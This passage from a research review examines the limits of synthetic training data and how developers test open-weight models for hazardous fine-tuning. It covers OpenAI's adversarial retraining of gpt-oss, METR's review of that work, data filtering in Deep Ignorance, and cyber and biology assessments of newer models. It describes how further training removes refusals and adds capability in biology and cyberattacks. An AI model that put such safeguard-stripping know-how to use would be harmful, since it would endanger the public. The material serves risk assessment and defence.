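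GPT-4 scored well above chance without the texts, so some of the real gain may have come from its own memory. The experiment therefore doesn't show exactly how much came from the library.

### Imitating a stronger model

Without source documents, the student depends on what the generator remembers. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, derive a limit on how much worse a student can do on the real task than on its synthetic training data:

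gap ≤ C × (distance from task to generator + distance from generator to data) + sampling error

Here C is the largest possible loss on one example, and the distances measure how much the distribution of examples differs between the real task, the generator's output and the final dataset. More synthetic data can shrink the sampling error, but it doesn't bring the generator closer to the task. The formula gives only an upper limit on error, so a student may do better than it suggests, as the chess models did.

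A student model can seem to match its teacher without becoming more capable. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But fine-tuning did not improve the students' scores on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them.

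The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, a LLaMA model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training on 150 million tokens it did so in 81%. Its tone was authoritative in 98% of its answers, up from 57%. When asked about a machine learning method, one student wrote an answer laid out just like ChatGPT's, with an overview and a list of differences, but nearly everything in it was wrong. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

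Style may be easier to copy because it is the same in every example, while most facts appear in only a few. This fits Li and colleagues' broader thesis that models first learn whichever pattern explains the data most simply.

Narrow imitation worked better. The team also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions collection, and trained separate students on these. The scores on the real questions were:

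| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's short questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The scores don't measure knowledge alone, because the test required an exact match with the expected answer. A student trained to chat might lose points for its wording, and one trained on short answers might gain some. The students trained on only 6,000 examples, so much of the improvement probably came from better recall of facts they had already learned.

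Gudibande and colleagues argued that broad imitation would need a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus, and doubted this was feasible. Developers now generate data on that scale. The synthetic data for Arcee's Trinity models was over 50,000 times the size of the largest set in their 2023 experiment, although most of it was rewritten web pages. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what imitation can achieve on a very large scale.

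Two studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of training material can matter more than the strength of the teacher. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a larger model's unprompted text helped a small model less than text it had generated itself. Cai and colleagues found that a small set of well-chosen solutions from a stronger teacher made reinforcement learning much more effective. Neither study repeated the ChatGPT experiment.

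### Training on unfamiliar facts

Training a model on true facts it doesn't know can make it answer other questions wrongly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

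The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on a separate set of questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples it has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning a set made up entirely of known facts would give an accuracy of about 44%, and learning one made up entirely of unknown facts about 29%.

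The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After full training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had reliably got right at the start. After equally long training on facts it already half knew, it still correctly answered more than 97% of those questions. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

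*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two later findings about the cause. The first is that a fine-tuned model responds to a question it can't answer the way it learned to respond to unknown questions in training. If it was trained to state unfamiliar names confidently, it will probably answer other unfamiliar questions confidently too. The second finding, from 2025, is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so they turn up where they don't belong.

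Varied text seems to help a model learn new facts with less of this harm, provided that the facts are right. Gekhman and colleagues trained on bare questions and answers, while Yang and colleagues' rewritten library presented its contents in many different ways. When Yang's team asked for longer summaries from memory, the model trained on the original library made many more false claims. The one trained on the rewritten library made only a few more and included more of the important points.

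### How a generator's guesses enter the data

A generator asked for a thousand exercises on a subject has no natural place to write "I don't know", so it may fill its gaps with guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of an independent testing firm, describes a test called AA-Omniscience that helps to show how common such guessing is. The test consists of 3,000 private factual questions, which models answer in their own words without search or other tools. The firm calls the tendency to guess the hallucination rate:

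hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

A model that always admitted ignorance would score 0%, and one that never did would score 100%. The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give these rates for October and November:

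| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The Claude and GPT models ran at their maximum effort setting, and Carbon ran at high.

A model that knows more can still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but it also guessed more often. This guessing rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier set of questions, the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since revised the questions, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

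The share of false answers in a dataset depends on both the model's accuracy and how often it guesses. Carbon failed to answer 42% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those (its hallucination rate) and declined the rest, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong answers. If a developer discarded the questions Carbon declined, about 7% of the remaining answers would be false. For a model with the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 59%, the figure would be 30%.

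Sampling several answers to each question can expose some of these guesses, because a model that doesn't know may give a different answer each time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling can't distinguish it from a correct one.

The problem is much worse in subjects the generator barely knows. Suppose it knows 5% of the facts in a specialised field and is as likely to guess there as elsewhere. If it guesses on 59% of the questions it doesn't know, it would answer about 61% of all the questions, and 92% of those answers would be false. If it guesses on only 4%, it would answer about 9% of all the questions, and about 43% of those answers would be false. A more cautious generator produces a much smaller dataset with a lower share of errors, but the same number of true facts.

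## What have tests of hazardous fine-tuning found?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so tests of the released version don't show how dangerous the model could become. Further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones. Further training might also make the model more capable, but few groups have published measurements of this effect.

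### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the company tried, before the release, to make the model as capable as possible in two hazardous areas, biology and cyberattacks. The team used OpenAI's own best training methods to simulate an adversary with strong technical skills, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but not enough to build such a model from scratch.

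The researchers tested whether the retrained model would reach the level OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They mainly compared the retrained model with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below that level.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on all the others. The non-profit SecureBio ran further tests, on which Wallace and colleagues describe the two models' average results as similar. However, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that gpt-oss remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

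Training for cyberattacks achieved less. Scores on professional-level security problems rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level problems at least once. That many attempts might be practical in private, but needing them would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

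The team also compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the four in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. The team did not retrain the other three, so the comparison probably understates what an adversary could do with them, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

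Even if each new model adds little risk, the total risk can become large. If each of ten releases scored two points above the best earlier open model, none would look like a significant advance, but together they would raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give this kind of gradual rise as a reason to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the added risk.

### METR's review

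OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review the method before the release. In an account published in October 2025, METR said it had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight, apparently because it considered the sixth urgent recommendation only partly done.

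One recommendation exposed an error in a biology test. METR paid particular attention to this test because it was the only one of four on which o3 had not beaten human experts, so its result seemed likely to affect whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

METR's main reservation concerns the sixth urgent recommendation, to provide clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it makes an overall judgement based on test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share the thresholds or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check how the retrained model compared with o3, but not how far it was from the level that would have counted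 as High.

The review was also narrow, because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of OpenAI's paper, and it did.

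The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to repeat every test with a set-up in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best one. It had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. It also kept a biology test that a reviewer wanted to drop as unrealistic, because no other test measured the same ability.

### Models that never read the dangerous text

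A developer can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full text and the others after filtering out documents about biology that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

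The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on harmless questions that stand in for hazardous biology. They did no better than chance on the version of that test without answer options.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps (parameter updates) and about 300 million tokens. In earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining, which suppress knowledge a model already has, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering therefore improved resistance more than tenfold.

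O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than extra steps. The dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, according to their makers, even though the material was a fairly harmless substitute. Nobody yet knows how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

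Filtering did not stop the models from performing well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer along with the question. Adding a safeguard that suppresses hazardous topics did prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further and given the information. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably offers limited extra help.

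They also tried to strengthen the protection by adding deliberately false text about the subject, written by another AI model. This produced no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false text was not meant to teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect it made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test questions. A higher score after training on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned hazardous facts.

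The models were small and much less capable than leading ones, and the experiment covered only one subject. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* studied models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. It found that, in some cases, further training could quickly recover knowledge that had been excluded from the original training data.

The gpt-oss study also found little benefit from filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from the model's pretraining data and reduced other biology text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on about twice as much biology-related text. The two did about equally well on biology tests, possibly because halving the text on a subject still leaves many mentions of most facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove the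 relevant documents altogether.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering training data can work, but its success may depend on how developers do it. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as writing abusive text. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes results hard to compare.

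### Elicitation or new teaching?

The two experiments provide different evidence about elicitation and teaching. gpt-oss could have improved in biology because it stopped refusing, got better at using the web, or learned more biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the first two. On one written test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model scored above human experts. Much of the knowledge behind the higher score must have been in the model before retraining.

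The cyber results fit this explanation. The original model never refused those tasks, and searching the web rarely helped, so neither of the main sources of improvement in biology was available. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches. The model had already been trained extensively in these skills, and further training on security problems improved them little.

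The gpt-oss study therefore shows much more about eliciting abilities a model already has than about teaching it new ones. It notes that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and leaves open whether a different kind of training would have added more.

*Deep Ignorance* is better evidence about teaching, because the researchers knew what they had removed. They also trained the models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid safeguards that only suppress knowledge, which shows that the knowledge was still in the parameters. It did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, so those models probably lacked the knowledge. The contrast supports Donoway and colleagues' argument that teaching takes far more information than elicitation.

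Even so, a model may be able to work out some of the contents of documents removed from its training data. Casper and colleagues describe evidence that models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could arise from harmless text in this way.

Neither experiment tested whether a model could learn a hazardous subject from its own text alone. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with real scientific writing, and OpenAI's team had specialist data and outside checks. Their results show what training can do with outside data and checks, which a closed loop would lack.

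### An upper estimate with an expiry date

Wallace and colleagues' result is a reasonable upper estimate of what a weaker actor could have achieved with gpt-oss at the time. If a well-equipped laboratory can't raise a model above a certain level, an actor with less money, weaker training software and no specialist data probably can't either. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

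O'Brien and colleagues explain that a failed attempt at hazardous fine-tuning gives only a lower bound on the worst case, the most that anyone could achieve, because a different method might have succeeded. OpenAI's team used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and acknowledges that it may have fallen short of the model's maximum. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

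The estimate also assumes that the weaker actor works alone. If a better-equipped group retrains a model and publishes the result, anyone with suitable hardware can use it without repeating the work. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary, such as a biology company that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the new version.

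Above all, the result applies only to one model at one time. A newer model may start above the level that the retrained gpt-oss reached, and may respond better to the same training, so a developer can't rely on the result for a different model. Even for gpt-oss, the result becomes less informative over time, because later tools can make an old model more useful and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

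### Newer open-weight models

By mid-2026, open-weight models were much more capable than those in OpenAI's comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

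The strongest closed models were still well ahead of GLM-5.2. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed this gap a month later. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it before the planned release of its weights and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes twice as many isn't necessarily twice as capable.

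The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. In OpenAI's tests a year earlier, no model had got through any of the simulated networks unaided. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it is clearly out of date to conclude that open models pose little cyber risk because they can't complete such attacks. UK AISI still finds that leading open-weight models consistently trail closed ones on its tests, but says that how large the gap is and whether it is closing are open questions.

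These assessments don't replace the gpt-oss study, because they mostly measure what a model can do as its developer supplies it. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed. CAISI's biology test measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the US models did, which shows that its safeguards were weaker but not that it knew more hazardous biology. A model that made up its answers could have produced the same result.

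Casper and colleagues identify gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing the effects of hazardous fine-tuning before release. This may change, as Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI published joint guidance for developers of such models in November 2026. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release. They also report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so developers who run these tests have no agreed standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

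## How far do these limits hold back an adversary without experts or experiments?

Consider an adversary who can download an open-weight model and pay to fine-tune it, but has no experts to consult and no way to run experiments. The adversary wants the model to learn hazardous facts it doesn't know, using training data the model writes itself. The argument that this can't work has two premises:

1. A model can learn new contingent facts, such as the result of an unpublished measurement, only if information about them comes from outside the model.
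2. This adversary has neither experts nor experiments to provide that information.

Self-generated data therefore can't supply the missing facts. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Li and colleagues apply to closed loops. Some of the model's statements about a measurement will be true by luck. If a question has 20 answers that are equally plausible to the model, about one guess in 20 will be correct, but nothing distinguishes it from the other 19.

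### Telling whether the training worked

The adversary also has no reliable way to tell whether the training succeeded, because a confident wrong answer looks like a right one. In a study by Gudibande and colleagues, crowd workers rated models trained to imitate ChatGPT highly, even though the training had not improved the models' scores on tests of knowledge.

Suppose one training attempt in ten teaches a model something true. Suppose also that the model sounds confident after 95% of the successful attempts and 90% of the failed ones. If the model sounds confident, the chance that the training worked is

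(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 10.5%

compared with 10% before anyone asked it a question. Confidence is therefore almost useless as a test. Automatic scores can mislead too. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, deliberately false text often raised the filtered models' scores.

However, a correct answer is still correct even if the person reading it can't check it. The difficulty of checking therefore protects much less against a model that already has the knowledge than against one that lacks it.

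### Where the argument does not apply

The conclusion follows only if the model lacks the facts in question and the adversary has no outside source of information, so it has several exceptions.

The most important is knowledge the model already has, which only needs eliciting. In the gpt-oss study, much of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing to answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to several leading models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The novices with access did better on seven of eight benchmarks, and they beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But the models often did better still alone, so much of the relevant knowledge was already in the models, and the novices didn't draw all of it out.

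A model may also work out things that its training text implies but doesn't state. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, and Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that models could do this with hazardous knowledge.

Published text is another exception because it comes from outside the model, so the argument covers only facts that nobody has published or that the adversary can't find. But an adversary who has the text may still struggle to get a model to learn it well. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on relevant scientific writing for up to 10,000 steps.

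The argument is also much weaker in fields where software gives automatic feedback, such as mathematics, programming and parts of computer security. Much of experimental biology has no such check, which is why OpenAI needed laboratory tests to learn which of its models' protein designs worked. Assessors who find a low limit in one field therefore can't assume the same limit in another.

Any ceiling depends on the strongest generator the adversary can use, so it rises when a stronger one comes out. Weaker models have gained capability from stronger models' output. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have improved quickly, so an estimate based on last year's open models may already be too low.

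Few real people fit the description of the adversary exactly, since expertise is a matter of degree. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that how much AI helps may depend on what its user already knows. An assessor who assumes an adversary with no expertise should therefore say so. For the same reason, METR asked OpenAI to specify the computing power, machine-learning skill and data it assumed an adversary would have.

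### The dispute over hands-on knowledge

Even a model that knows the relevant facts may not be enough, because someone has to carry out the work. Researchers disagree about how large a barrier this is, and much of the dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that assessments overrate written information. One Soviet production site, for instance, took five years to produce a weapon even though the institute that had designed it supplied samples and extensive protocols. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They also needed three years of testing to adapt the process to local conditions.

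She attributes this to several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know everything they do that makes an experiment succeed. Some belongs to a team and is mostly lost when its members separate, and some is part of how an organisation works. On this view, AI-written instructions are only more written information. A novice can't spot the errors in them, and even flawless instructions don't provide the skill to carry them out. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not reading.

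Brent and McKelvey (2025) think this barrier is overrated. In their RAND report, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that language models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed, so relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They judge that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user through hazardous work, based on conversations in which they found the models' guidance accurate. Those conversations are good evidence that the models had relevant knowledge, but they don't show how often a novice would succeed with the models' help.

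The biosecurity organisation SecureBio takes a position between these two. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate routine laboratory skills from expert judgement, such as the ability to diagnose an undocumented failure. They accept that expert judgement often takes years to acquire and is a real barrier for novices, but they consider routine skills much easier to learn than critics suggest. They warn against treating everything a novice lacks as one large obstacle, and think it matters more which skills a harmful outcome would require.

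This distinction explains part of the disagreement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example comes from a large state programme that had to coordinate many kinds of expertise, so it may not show how difficult a less ambitious project would be. But the fact that many people learn routine skills doesn't show that a novice could combine them into a complete project without help.

The dispute is about how well a model can pass knowledge to a person, while the limits on self-generated data restrict what the model can learn in the first place. If Brent and McKelvey are right, what a model already knows is more dangerous than many assessments assume, but the model still can't learn unpublished measurements from its own text. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, some of the necessary skill was never written down, so a model can't pass it on by writing more.

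### A trial with novices

Until recently, there was little direct evidence from laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes help with knowledge from help with practical skill, and notes that researchers had made few public, systematic attempts to measure the second. Testing dangerous work directly could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often test similar but harmless tasks instead, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

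*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. It took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models.

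Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that covered general laboratory techniques. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to. The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks:

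| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row covers only four people with AI and five without, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among regular attenders.

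There were other signs that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the data don't rule out a slight disadvantage or a success rate more than twice as high.

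The trial was too small to determine whether AI helped people complete the core tasks, because far fewer finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated the tasks separately, so the results don't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

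The participants may also have got less from the models than a more skilled user would. For example, two in five of those with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

The trial shows how much practical help novices got from the knowledge already in the models of mid-2025. It did not test the limits of self-generated data, because nobody trained a model and the participants had a working laboratory, which gave them the experimental feedback that the adversary in the argument lacks.

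### Missing skill or wrong advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from SecureBio and RAND, studied the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They offer this as another explanation for the low completion rates, which some people took as proof that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier.

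They looked at one task that required planning on a computer before starting at the bench. Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several things, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56, suggesting that practical skill was the main obstacle, but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan.

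The 41% figure may be too high for the group as a whole, since the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work, but wrong plans clearly caused many of the failures. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices can't reliably spot a model's errors, but it weakens the case that practical skill was the main barrier in this trial. Better models can fix wrong advice, unlike a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find a larger benefit.

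The trial is weak evidence about current models. Its participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

### What follows for risk assessment

An assessment should first establish what the base model already knows, because the ceiling applies only to what it doesn't know. The gpt-oss study showed that a refusal is not evidence of ignorance. A single wrong answer is only weak evidence, since Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they rarely state. If a model improves a lot after very little training, it probably had the ability already, as Donoway and colleagues' work on elicitation suggests.

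Experts should then score the answers for correctness, which CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not measure. Ideally, they would not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, so that a more confident style doesn't influence them. Standard benchmarks are no longer enough to rule out a risk. Luca Righetti, who worked on the novice trial, points out in an account METR published (2026) that AI models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks.

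Assessors should also decide in advance what a given result would mean. Before seeing the results of the novice trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They expected more success and more benefit from AI than the trial found. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Although this is only a judgement, it gives assessors a way to relate a laboratory result to a level of risk.

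Each assessment also needs repeating as models improve. A workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a growing gap between what tests can show and what leading models can do. Four new leading models came out during the novice trial. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests done for each release are still a good guide. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people over a year of dedicated work. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials. He also notes that some important risks, such as AI helping teams of experts, will be much harder to study.

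Righetti's schedule depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. Developers can't do that once they have released a model's weights for anyone to download, so they need to do more of the testing before release and allow for better tools and training methods that may appear later.

For the same reasons, assessors should not count the ceiling as a safeguard by itself. Developers can test a safeguard and strengthen it if it proves too weak, but they don't have that control over the ceiling, which depends on what a particular model doesn't know and what a particular adversary can't find out. Righetti advises companies to develop their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. An assessor can reasonably give a low probability to a model learning unpublished experimental facts from its own text, but that probability doesn't cover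 the danger from what the model already knows.
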